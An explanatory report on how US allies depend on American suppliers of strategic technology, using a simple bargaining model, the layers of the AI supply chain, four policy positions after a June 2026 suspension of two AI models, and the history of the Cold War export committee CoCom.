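# Allied dependence on a single supplier of strategic technology, from CoCom to AI compute

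## What it means to depend on one supplier

Since 1949, US allies have bought much of their most advanced technology, including mainframe computers and AI chips, from American firms, whose sales the US government can block. Such restrictions mostly target rivals, but they have also affected allies. In the 1960s, the US refused to let France buy the large American computers it wanted for its nuclear weapons programme. In June 2026, Anthropic, an American AI developer, withdrew two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 18 days after a US order barred foreign nationals from using them.

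The dominant supplier is the country whose firms provide most of a technology and whose government can block its sale. An ally depends on that supplier when losing access would hurt the ally badly and it could not soon replace the technology. A party's fallback is what it has left if it makes no deal, such as a weaker product or another buyer. A second source is another supplier, domestic or foreign, that can replace the dominant one. Leverage is the ability to change the other side's terms because that side would lose something without a deal. A dependent country can still have leverage, most obviously when its firms hold a chokepoint, a stage of production that few firms control and others cannot do without.

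### Why dependence gives power

Trade benefits both sides, so both lose when it stops, but seldom equally. Hirschman (1945), in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, argued that the political power of trade comes from this difference. He had in mind Nazi Germany's dealings with the small states of south-eastern Europe. Germany took a large part of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for a very small share of Germany's trade. A break would have been disastrous for Bulgaria but only a nuisance for Germany, so Germany could ask for things that had nothing to do with trade. Hirschman called this the influence effect. The economic historian Barry Eichengreen recounts that economists ignored the book for decades and have only lately come back to it.

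Total trade volume is a poor guide to this kind of power. A country may spend more on imported clothing than on imported computers and still be far more vulnerable to losing its computer supply, because many countries make clothing. *International Power*, an economics paper that builds on the same idea, measures one country's power over another by starting with the gap in their import dependence and giving more weight to goods that are hard to replace.

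In *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman (1978) faulted his earlier book for ignoring the counter-forces that lopsided relations set off. One is that a dominant country divides its attention among many partners, while a dependent country keeps its attention on the dominant one and has stronger reasons to find a way out.

How quickly a country can switch suppliers also matters. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished sensitivity, which is how much a cut-off hurts before a country has changed anything, from vulnerability, which is how much it still hurts after the country has tried its alternatives. If a ministry loses its frontier model (one of the most capable AI models available at the time) on a Monday and its work stops that day, but by Friday it is running a nearly equal model from another firm, the ministry is highly sensitive but not very vulnerable.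 Vulnerability is what gives a supplier lasting power over the ministry, though a short cut-off at a bad moment can still do plenty of damage if the ministry is sensitive.

These ideas mostly concern pairs of countries. *Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looks instead at networks, such as the internet and the SWIFT system for messages between banks. In Farrell's summary, many networks grow unevenly, so that a few nodes have far more connections than the rest, and several of the most important networks centre on the United States. A state with legal authority over the central nodes can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") and watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). Allies are also vulnerable. The paper opens with the American sanctions on Iran of May 2018, many of which applied to foreign firms that might have no presence in the United States. European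 governments protested, but the sanctions still had force, largely because so much of the world's finance runs through American institutions.

*Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study that compares Cold War export controls with today's controls on China, accepts that chokepoints give real power but makes a good case that politics erodes it. The state that holds the chokepoint extends its restrictions further than it needs to, partners grow reluctant to enforce them, and the target adapts. This argument is about rivals. An ally that is refused a technology can adapt too, but it usually wants to keep buying, so it cares more about the terms of supply than about ending its dependence.

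### A simple bargaining model

Suppose an ally and a supplier can make a deal that is worth V in total to the two of them. If talks fail, the ally has its fallback, a, and the supplier has its own, s. A deal makes sense only when V is larger than a + s, and the difference, V − a − s, is the gain they can share. If they split that gain evenly, the ally gets its fallback plus half the gain:

a + (V − a − s)/2 = (V + a − s)/2

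This is a simple case of the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950.

Suppose a deal between an ally and its supplier is worth 100 in total. Without a deal, the ally would get 20 and the supplier, which has other customers, would get 60. The deal therefore adds 20, and if the two sides split that gain equally, the ally ends up with 30. The ally can improve on this by developing a second source, which in this example raises its fallback from 20 to 35. It can also gain control of an input the supplier needs, so that failing to reach a deal would hurt the supplier more and the supplier's fallback would drop from 60 to 30.

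| Case | a | s | Gain to share | Ally's share of a deal | Ally's result with no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Second source | 35 | 60 | 5 | 37.5 | 35 |
| Input the supplier needs | 20 | 30 | 50 | 45 | 20 |

The numbers are illustrative, but whatever the numbers, as long as the two sides reach a deal, the ally gains half a point for each point added to its own fallback or taken off the supplier's. The input does better in the table only because it lowers s by 30, while the second source raises a by 15.

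If the supplier refuses anyway (last column), the ally with a second source still has 35, while the ally with the input has 20, no better than before. If the supplier refuses with probability p for reasons outside the bargain, such as a security scare, the second source adds an average of 7.5(1 − p) + 15p to the ally's result, and the input adds an average of 15(1 − p). With these numbers, the second source adds more than the input when p is above one third and less when p is below it.

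Second sources also cost money. If this one cost the ally 9, it would pay for itself only if the chance of a refusal were above one in five. This is one reason it can be sensible for a government to subsidise a domestic industry that loses money every year. It also makes the subsidy hard to defend when nobody can say how likely a refusal is. If the ally's fallback rose above 40, there would be no gain left to share, and the ally would do better on its own.

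The model leaves out threats, domestic politics and security guarantees, any of which can outweigh the factors it includes. A supplier can worsen the ally's fallback by threatening tariffs on unrelated goods. A government may have to reject terms that are better than nothing because its voters would not accept them. An ally that relies on American troops could lose more than chips in a dispute, so its true fallback may be well below a.

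### What an export licence does

The supplier is a single actor in the model, but in practice a company sells the technology and its government can require permission for the sale. An export control is a legal rule that requires government permission, called an export licence, to send goods, software or know-how to a foreign country or person. Most American exports don't need a licence. For dual-use products, which have both civilian and military applications, the exporter checks whether the item is on a control list, then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If the combination calls for a licence, the exporter applies to the US Commerce Department, which can grant it, refuse it, or grant it with conditions, such as a ban on resale. Sharing controlled know-how with a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States.

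Some controls apply to specific buyers. The Entity List, as *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes it, names firms, research institutes and individuals that need a licence to buy American products and technologies. The legal basis for these controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the president broad authority to impose them and has no expiration date.

A buyer can rely on its contract with the seller only if the government that controls the export permits the sale. That government can delay its permission, attach conditions to it, or change its rules after the buyer has planned years of work around the product.

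The US foreign direct product rule also brings foreign-made goods under US control, even if they never enter the United States, when their makers used US technology or software. This is an extraterritorial control, a rule by which one country regulates sales made by foreign firms from foreign soil. Because American firms lead in chip-design software and in much of the equipment for making chips, US restrictions on sales to China have also affected what Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can sell there. An ally that turns to a foreign chipmaker as a second source remains partly dependent on the United States if that chipmaker uses American tools, because the US government may be able to block that sale as well.

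The United States has sometimes set such rules with its allies. From 1949 to 1994, they agreed through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) what not to sell to communist states.

### How the layers of AI supply fit together

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the production of AI into 14 layers and 137 elements, down to inputs such as helium. Five stages are enough to show where bargaining power lies. A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. A design firm draws the circuit, usually without owning a factory. A foundry buys the machines and makes chips to other firms' designs. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres and rent out compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Finally, a developer uses that compute to train a model and sells access to it. A hospital in Lyon or Osaka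 that pays for access depends on all five stages.

Allies hold some of these stages. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. In fabrication, Taiwan's TSMC had a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). South Korea's Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares cover both older and newer chips, so they probably understate TSMC's share of the advanced chips that AI needs.

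A finished AI chip also contains fast memory, much of it from South Korea, which is joined to the processor in a step called packaging. According to the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, which allows researchers to trace them through customs records.

The other stages are mostly American. Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips. Its main rival in volume is Google, whose TPU chips reach the market through the US firm Broadcom. *AI chips*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000, with as much computing power as 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Google is a second source for a customer worried about Nvidia's prices, but not for an ally worried about the US government, which controls both companies.

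Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three largest cloud companies and, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, almost certainly the three largest for AI too. AI developers depend on them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using compute equal to about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic about 1.2 million, nearly all of it rented. About 70% of the most compute-intensive language models of recent years came from the United States, according to the bank MUFG's newsletter *The AI Weekly* (2026).

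An ally cut off from American technology has a better fallback for models than for chips. If it loses an American frontier model, it can turn to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with enough compute can run it without the developer's permission. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the best of these trailed the best closed models by about four months in early 2026. Huawei is the best-known designer of AI chips outside the United States, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that it will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. A shortage of chips would also weaken the fallback for models, because an open-weight model is of little use without chips to run it.

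### Where the compute is and who owns it

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. All other countries, including America's allies, share the remaining 18% or so. The American share is growing, and reportedly reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, all the major AI data centres publicly reported across Europe appear to have less computing power combined than a single site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that serves Anthropic.

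Epoch AI calculates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies also build data centres abroad, so they own some of the compute on allied soil. The host government can tax and regulate such a site, and could perhaps seize it in an emergency. But the next shipment of chips still needs a US government licence, and an American head office may control the software that runs there.

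Liu and Turobov show how much location and ownership can differ. Firms with headquarters in Switzerland take part in nine of the 137 elements, but only one takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnam has the opposite pattern. Its firms take part in one element, while four take place in the country, including the assembly and testing of chips. Having either the firms or the activity gives a government some bargaining power, but does not by itself give it control.

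Many governments do not seem to have looked for the materials, machines or services that their supplier would miss. Liu and Turobov reviewed 117 policy documents and found that about a third of all references to the supply chain concerned four elements: public subsidy, standards, rules on where data is stored, and national datasets. A third of the 137 elements were never mentioned. In the bargaining model, those documents are mostly about raising a. An ally that wants to lower s has to know what its supplier would miss, and policies tend to leave those elements out.

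## Four views on how allies should secure access

The suspension of two American models in June 2026 started an argument among US allies about how to secure their access to AI. Some want to negotiate better terms with Washington, while others want to build a substitute for American technology. A third group thinks allies should concentrate on supplying things that American firms cannot do without. Many US officials reply that Washington must keep the power to withhold its technology.

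Few governments hold only one of these positions. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), A.J. Bhadelia, who runs government affairs at the Canadian AI developer Cohere, described governments that will work with American technology where they can and "build around what we can't". Governments still have to set priorities because their money and diplomatic attention are limited, and those priorities depend largely on how they expect the United States to behave.

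### Bargain within the alliance

The case for bargaining starts with the cost of building frontier models. An essay from the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, cites a forecast that training one such model will cost more than a billion US dollars by 2027. France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have all put billions into domestic AI, and none has produced a model that matches the best American or Chinese ones. A rich government could find a billion dollars once, but it would have to find the money, chips, electricity and staff again for each new generation of models.

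The essay also argues that second-best models aren't good enough for the most important uses, such as cybersecurity. Models like Mythos are unusually good at finding flaws in software, so a cybersecurity agency with an older model may miss flaws that an attacker with a newer one can find. Australia had already waited two months for Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic restricted to trusted cybersecurity organisations. On this view, a government would do better to shorten the wait for the best models than to spend its budget on a mediocre national one.

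The Centre wants Australia to ask for priority access for trusted allies. Failing that, Washington could at least give national security agencies and vetted organisations access to the strongest models for defensive work. Where the US government fears that users can get around a model's safeguards, independent experts, including those at Australia's new AI Safety Institute, would test the model and recommend fixes. Australia would argue that allies with good AI can protect their own infrastructure and earn the money to pay for their defence. Britain is reportedly already lobbying for a list of approved countries.

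Ren Ito, a former Japanese diplomat who co-founded the Tokyo company Sakana AI, worries more about the speed of AI development than its cost. In *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US*, Ito (2026) argued that a lead in AI can vanish within months, so a government that backs a national champion has to keep catching up. Ito thinks countries should try to secure reliable access to the best models wherever they appear, which for close allies means preserving access to American models first. They should also learn to switch between several models, because cutting an organisation off from one model achieves little if it can easily switch to another. And they should employ enough experts of their own to judge which models are useful and which are risky.

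Switching is a cheap way to improve an ally's fallback, and it protects well against an outage, a price rise or a dispute with one company. It protects less well against action by the US government, which has authority over every American developer. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 model following discussions with the administration. To cover that risk, an agency needs a model from outside the United States, and the strongest ones it could run itself are mostly Chinese.

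The bargaining position also has to specify what allies would be promised and what they would give in return. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) does this in the most detail. It expects Washington to offer different countries different versions of the same AI systems, roughly as it has sometimes kept its best weapons and sold allies slightly less capable ones. It therefore argues that allies should settle early what determines the level they receive, when Washington may restrict it, and what protects them from a sudden withdrawal. In return, they would accept common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, check who the end users are and limit what they pass on to others. Washington could still revoke access, but only in emergencies.

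American officials could plausibly accept such a deal, since it addresses their worries about leaks, but it is much less clear what would hold them to it. The proposal's only penalty for abusing the power to revoke is that allies would look harder for alternatives, which is a weak deterrent unless they can find some. Dean Ball, a former adviser on the administration's AI strategy, expects the United States to end up with an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. The Centre, which reports this forecast, calls such a regime perhaps the worst possible outcome for countries like Australia. Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, was more relaxed, calling the June controls "teething problems".

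### Build a second source

People who want a second source think access isn't secure if someone else can revoke it, however friendly that supplier is. They often talk about a "kill switch", the ability of a foreign government or company to turn off a service. According to Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute in Washington, the French Council for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Affairs, an official body, called the June suspension the materialisation of that switch. President Emmanuel Macron has argued more broadly for European sovereignty, in digital technology as well as defence, since a speech at the Sorbonne in 2017.

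The European Commission's Technological Sovereignty Package of June 2026, which includes a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, aims to ensure that no supplier can shut off sensitive public workloads, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. In *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, Saran (2026) concludes that the British government cannot rely on allies and should fix start-up funding and build a fuller set of technologies at home.

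The argument is stronger for AI models than for most earlier technologies. A country that buys a fighter aircraft has a mostly finished product, even if it still needs spare parts. A hosted model runs on the supplier's servers and is used over the internet, so it remains under the supplier's control. The supplier can slow it down, remove functions, monitor its use or switch it off, so each ministry or hospital that adopts the model adds to what the ally could lose.

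A second source can be worth having even if it is not the best in the world. A hospital that uses a frontier model to draft discharge letters could probably manage with one that is a year old, but a cybersecurity agency facing attackers with the newest models might not. This explains some of the disagreement with the United States Studies Centre. Its examples come mostly from national security, where using a weaker model does the most harm, while the European proposals are mainly about keeping public services running.

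The sharpest criticism of digital sovereignty comes from the US State Department. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, has called it "backward and counterproductive". The State Department's *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* imagines forty governments that each promise a sovereign cloud and a sovereign model, then spend billions on nearly identical companies in markets too small to support even one of them. The essay calls the result "synchronized mediocrity". Fried recounts a related complaint from Alex Karp, the head of the American software firm Palantir, that Europeans who choose suppliers for political reasons can end up with the appearance of sovereignty and a weaker military.

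Helberg and Karp both speak for the selling side, but the point about small markets is good, though it applies more to forty separate projects than to a joint one. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) contrasts two European attempts at building together. Airbus, the aircraft maker, had a company with a balance sheet, responsibility for delivering a product, and launch customers with binding orders. Gaia-X, a plan for a European cloud, had a standards association, little capital and nobody responsible for any particular product. It never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. So allies can build a second source jointly, but only if they hand over money and control, and European governments still compete over where the computers will go and whose firm will lead.

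Funding is another obstacle. Brookings estimates that a credible joint effort in industrial AI would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds can provide tens of billions. It suggests public purchasing as a partial solution. EU public authorities buy about 2 trillion euros of goods, services and works each year. If they committed even a small share of that to European or allied AI systems, suppliers could borrow against the orders, and governments would not first need to agree on a new tax or a common bond.

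Even a well-funded project would probably run on American chips. Japan's Noetra, which is developing models for robots and factories with investment from 44 companies and organisations, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors. Noetra would give Japan a second source of models but leave it dependent on the United States for hardware. Brookings suggests joint stockpiles of chips, more efficient training and domestic chips for running models rather than training them, but accepts that none of this would close the gap in frontier compute. A stockpile would still help temporarily, because chips already installed in Japan would keep working if Washington refused the next shipment.

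### Hold something the supplier needs

An ally can try to make the supplier more dependent on it, instead of reducing its own dependence. In 2020, a policy panel of Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party called this "strategic indispensability," meaning that Japan should supply things that other countries cannot easily do without. Brookings lists what allies can use for this purpose today. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply the lithography machines, optics, measuring equipment, silicon wafers, chemicals and fast memory that American AI depends on.

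Some supporters see this as the basis for a better kind of alliance. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, describes a trade in which allies get American software and AI infrastructure and the United States gets access to allied chipmaking, minerals and advanced manufacturing. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, he sees this as a narrow path to a stable order, if the US can persuade its allies to play their part. Pax Silica is the American initiative to organise such supply chains. American data centres will still need Korean memory even if shared values fade after an election.

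Others think allies would do better as a group. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argued that middle powers cannot achieve independence in AI but can gain influence by combining complementary strengths. Chatham House, the London think tank, complains that they are not yet pooling resources to gain collective leverage over the United States and China. If the Netherlands alone objects to how Washington treats it, the United States can put pressure on that one country, but if Japan and South Korea object too, pressure on any one of them is less likely to work and the United States has much more to lose.

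Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which countries would pool what needs scale, such as large training runs and computing infrastructure, and keep national control over how they use it. Each country would get access in proportion to its contribution. Major decisions would require a supermajority, so that no single member could dominate the group or block its decisions. The group would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and defence, where buyers care not only about price but also about who operates a system and under which country's law. The aim is to have enough alternatives and bargaining power that no single dependence turns into political subordination.

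Brookings also says that allies should not use their chokepoints to apply pressure, because doing so would invite the confrontation they want to avoid and mutual dependence should be reason enough for restraint. This makes diplomatic sense, but it weakens the leverage that chokepoints give allies. In the bargaining model, an input helps an ally only if a failed deal over AI would interrupt its supply in some way. If Korean and Japanese firms would keep selling to American customers regardless, because they need the revenue, Washington loses nothing by refusing their governments.

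Mutual dependence can deter a cut-off without an open threat. Washington may be unsure whether an ally would keep selling to it afterwards. A cut-off might also do damage that nobody planned. For example, a chemical plant in Japan that ran its production on an American model might have to slow down without it. But an ally that promises never to withhold anything gives up part of its leverage, and one that does withhold hurts its own exporters. The firm that controls the chokepoint may also have quite different aims from its government.

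The Chicago Policy Review article adds that, in the longer term, the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the more pressure Washington faces to build a domestic alternative. A chokepoint may therefore be most useful shortly before the United States starts paying for a replacement. Brookings also expects Washington to push back against the coalition. It could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten cloud contract terms, use security ties to discourage countries from joining, or invoke its tariff powers over semiconductors.

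### Leave the supplier free to withhold

Officials who want to keep the power to refuse have three main arguments. The most familiar is that technology leaks. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, called critical technology and supply chains the "crown jewels" of the American economy and told Congress about a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia. FDD Action (2026), which lobbies for a hard line on China, says China is catching up partly through smuggling, remote use of foreign data centres, weak allied controls and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one.

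Tarun Chhabra of the AI developer Anthropic made the same complaint in testimony prepared for Congress, arguing that American agreements with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had come too slowly to stop China from stockpiling (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*). Chhabra wanted allies to match American restrictions. Feith, a former White House official, also told senators in *AI and the American Dream* (2026) that export controls are essential to preserving the American advantage. Feith pointed to the government's 2025 AI Action Plan, under which the United States would press allies to align with its controls and not "backfill" them by selling what American firms may not.

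The record supports the worry about leaks, but it is weaker evidence against allies in particular. The two largest penalties Kessler listed fell on American companies. Applied Materials received a penalty of $252 million over chipmaking equipment, and Cadence one of $95 million over chip-design software. The third largest, $36 million, fell on the German firm Bosch. If American firms leak too, the better remedy may be more inspectors and stricter resale conditions for everybody. Kessler was asking for money to increase the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65.

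Some capabilities may also be too dangerous to spread at all. A model that can find and exploit software flaws could help criminals in a friendly country as easily as spies in a hostile one. Under Secretary Kessler defended the June order on these grounds, saying at a hearing that the government had acted on its evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). Fried describes this reasoning as non-proliferation. Governments apply the same reasoning to nuclear technology, where they hold that preventing its spread justifies some harm to allies.

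This argument points towards vetting every user, whatever their nationality. If a model is too dangerous for a German bank, it is presumably also dangerous in the hands of an American criminal, yet the June order applied only to foreign nationals. An official could answer that American police can arrest an American offender, and that an export control was the quickest legal tool available. Those are practical reasons for the order, but they do not rule out the vetted allied access proposed in the Australian essay.

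The third argument is that it would be unfair to give others the results on equal terms, because American companies and investors took the risks and paid for the data centres. Trump told Axios, "We are leading everybody by a lot," and warned that Europeans were "losing their way entrepreneurially". In March 2026, officials were considering a rule that would have required either foreign investment in American data centres or security guarantees for large exports of AI chips, according to Reuters' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* (2026). The Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule on worldwide chip permits about a week later, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), but the idea that access should be earned persisted.

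An ally's contribution can be money, minerals or a change in policy. In the spring, Helberg told Europeans that they belonged in the American technology network and that the question was whether Brussels would let them join (Nextgov, *State official to EU*, 2026). He named the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest online platforms compete, as the biggest point of friction. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, later told reporters that European legislation "is not up for negotiation". An ally may be willing to invest in return for access and still refuse to change its laws. The demands on allies could also increase again. In November 2026, Trump spoke of banning American companies from building data centres abroad, or of putting a "tremendous tax" on them (Morales, *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers*, 2026).

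### The American case for exporting widely

Many Americans who are just as worried about China draw the opposite conclusion about allies. One is Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, who argued in *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"* (2026) that the United States is the world's supplier of advanced compute and should export it, "just not to China". Fedasiuk also supports export controls. On a briefing call summarised in FDD Action's *Strengthening Export Controls* (2026), Fedasiuk and a colleague described controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment as one of the most important security tools Congress has, and stressed that the United States and its allies hold the chokepoints together. If allies help to restrict China's access, the United States has a lot to lose by treating them as adversaries.

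The commercial argument is that sales abroad pay for the next generation of models and chips, and spread American technical standards. The US government officially agrees. Its American AI Exports Program promotes the sale of everything from infrastructure to applications, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House technology director, has urged an aggressive push abroad. CSIS's *An "America First" Tech Stack Cannot Be America Alone* proposes including allied companies and promoting American and partner products together, which would suit allies fairly well because they would be sellers as well as customers.

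Advocates of wide export also fear that refusals will send customers to China. Five senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner, accepted in an August letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) that the administration may have had real security concerns in June, but objected to an "ad hoc and unpredictable" approach. They wrote that customers who cannot predict whether they will keep access will plan around the uncertainty, and that some will choose Chinese models. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, likewise told a panel that much of the world would probably, "at least on the margin", come to prefer Chinese open-weight models.

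The evidence for this shift is still thin. The senators noted that the share price of one Chinese lab roughly doubled after the suspension, but this reflects investors' expectations rather than allied governments' later purchases. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios in late June that it was "too early to tell" what such decisions would mean. Allies also have reason to hesitate. The Chicago Policy Review article warns that Europe would replace its dependence on the United States with one on China that is likely to be deeper and harder to contest.

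If Fedasiuk and the senators are right, though, allies have more leverage than they might think. American companies need foreign customers to pay for their enormous investments, so denying an ally access costs the United States something even when the ally controls no chokepoint. This leverage is weakened because the companies bear the cost over several years, while the officials who order the denial are focused on an immediate risk.

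### Factual questions that divide them

These views differ partly on values, such as how much a country should give up for independence. They also differ on four questions of fact, and there is evidence on each from the record since 1949.

1. Does a shared forum bind the supplier? Bargaining is worth much more if the United States keeps to rules that it has agreed with others. The early signs in AI are discouraging. The administration opposes setting AI rules through international governing bodies, although it still talks to allies about particular harms, as Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reported. Kessler told Congress that the June order had not needed sign-off from the State, Defense or Energy Departments. An ally that wants to be consulted is asking for a say that the procedure did not guarantee even to the State Department.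 CoCom, whose members met for 45 years, is the longest test of whether a forum can do better.

2. Does the supplier refuse friends? As in the bargaining model, a second source is worth its cost only if refusals are likely enough. The motive matters as well as the frequency. The United States refused computers to France in the 1960s because of what France itself meant to do with them, while in June 2026 it was worried about a model and allies lost access along with everyone else. Good relations might prevent a refusal that is aimed at an ally, but they offer less protection against a security scare.

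3. Can an ally build a second source in time? Noetra's plans call for a general model around fiscal year 2028 and one for robots around 2030, by which time American models will have moved on. Ito would call this a reason not to try. Supporters would answer that the fallback only has to be good enough to keep essential services going, and that open-weight models already provide a starting point. Chips would take longer, because an ally needs years to build a factory.

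4. Does a chokepoint survive pressure? An ally's hold over an input is worth little if the supplier can threaten it into giving way, or can pay for a replacement before the ally gets anything in return. Washington has put this kind of pressure on allies that were ahead of it in an important technology, first on Japan's chipmakers in the 1980s and more recently on the Netherlands over ASML.

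## Whether CoCom gave dependent allies a say

CoCom gave allies a real say over what the West sold to communist countries, but almost none over what the United States sold to the allies themselves. The allies got the embargo list cut by about a third in 1954, ended a stricter embargo on China in 1957, and resisted American attempts to use the common rules to punish Soviet behaviour. But Washington kept a separate power to refuse licences for American goods, and no vote in CoCom could overturn a refusal.

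### How the committee worked

The United States, Britain and France worked out the idea for CoCom in secret talks, and seven countries began meeting in January 1950. Eight more had joined by 1953, including West Germany and Japan. CoCom had no treaty, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, doubted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that the founders had ever written their agreement down. Members had no legal duty to follow CoCom's decisions or even to attend.

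This informality suited governments that did not want to defend an embargo at home. West German officials told OTA that CoCom would probably collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it, because France and others would refuse to acknowledge it publicly. The informality also kept exporters and voters from seeing which governments were blocking which exports. In 1968, a British MP asked what Washington had done to stop British computer sales to Eastern Europe, and whether countries that accepted such restrictions should be compensated. According to Hansard (1968), the record of the British Parliament, the minister Tony Benn replied that it would not be appropriate to reveal individual countries' positions.

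CoCom kept one list for weapons, one for nuclear materials and one for industrial goods. Members rarely argued about the first two. Most disputes were over the industrial list, because it covered dual-use goods such as computers, jet engines and air traffic control equipment. It had three levels. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive items without CoCom's permission, to sell others only in limited quantities, and to report sales of the rest and monitor how the buyer used them. They reviewed the lists every few years.

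Each government then applied the lists through its own laws, licensed its own exporters and prosecuted its own offenders. CoCom could not punish anyone, and even in the 1980s it had only about 14 staff. Standards varied a good deal. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987) found that when it was unclear whether CoCom controlled a product, American firms tended to turn down the order or ask for approval, while foreign firms were more likely to ship the goods.

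### One request, from application to decision

By late 1970, the British company International Computers Limited (ICL) wanted to sell two of its 1906A computers to the Institute of High Energy Physics at Serpukhov, near Moscow, for more than £5 million. To sell an embargoed item, a company needed an exception, a one-off permission that every CoCom member had to accept.

The exporter applied first to its own government. If the government supported the sale, it put the request to CoCom, whose delegates met every week in Paris. The delegates consulted their capitals, which looked at the technical specifications, the buyer, the intended use and whether the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere. In Washington in the late 1970s, according to OTA, the State Department passed each request to a working group that included the Defense, Commerce, Energy and Treasury Departments, with advice from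 the CIA. If these officials could not agree, the case went to more senior ones. CoCom allowed 18 days for a decision, then an automatic two-week extension, then further one-week extensions if the requesting country wanted them.

ICL's case took much longer. The United States objected, so in December 1970 the British prime minister, Edward Heath, raised the sale with President Nixon, who promised to have it re-examined. In March 1971, MPs asked Heath whether Nixon wanted on-site inspection and limits on how the Soviet institute used the computers, but Heath would not say, according to Hansard (1971). On 12 May, Nixon wrote to Heath that an arrangement "should be possible", according to a footnote in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Hansard (1971) records that on 2 July, Heath told Parliament that the Americans had withdrawn their objection and that the contract would include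 conditions to restrict the computers to peaceful uses.

Britain got its sale, but this required the attention of two heads of government and took more than six months after Heath's visit. A smaller ally could hardly have counted on that attention.

The United States could block even Britain's exports. In 1971, Britain asked to supply Poland with $6 million of equipment and know-how for mass-producing integrated circuits, and France wanted to make a similar sale worth $7–8 million. Records published by the State Department show that the stated purpose was to make parts for televisions, desk calculators and small computers. The United States blocked both sales because the circuits could also go into military equipment, and Britain and France asked it to reconsider. By April 1972, Heath and Nixon were discussing what assurances the United States needed, and Nixon (1972), in *Message From President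 Nixon to British Prime Minister Heath*, suggested settling that question in CoCom. By 1979, American businessmen were citing a sale of French semiconductor technology to Poland as evidence that CoCom's rules did not apply equally to everyone.

### What a veto was worth

Every CoCom decision needed unanimity, but the effect of a veto depended on what happened when members failed to agree. If they could not agree on a new control, trade went on as before, so even Luxembourg could block one. The embargo stayed in place unless everyone agreed to an exception, so one objection could stop a sale. In the terms of the bargaining model, an ally had a good fallback when Washington wanted to add an item to the list and a poor one when the ally wanted to sell an item already on it. In 1977, CoCom rejected 31 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of them.

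The same problem arose when members wanted to remove an item from the list. The National Academies wanted to keep unanimity for adding items but drop it for removing them. They argued that members who could not remove an outdated control would endorse it officially but enforce it badly. Lax enforcement let a dissatisfied ally get around a control, but it was risky for exporters, who could not know when Washington would single one out for punishment.

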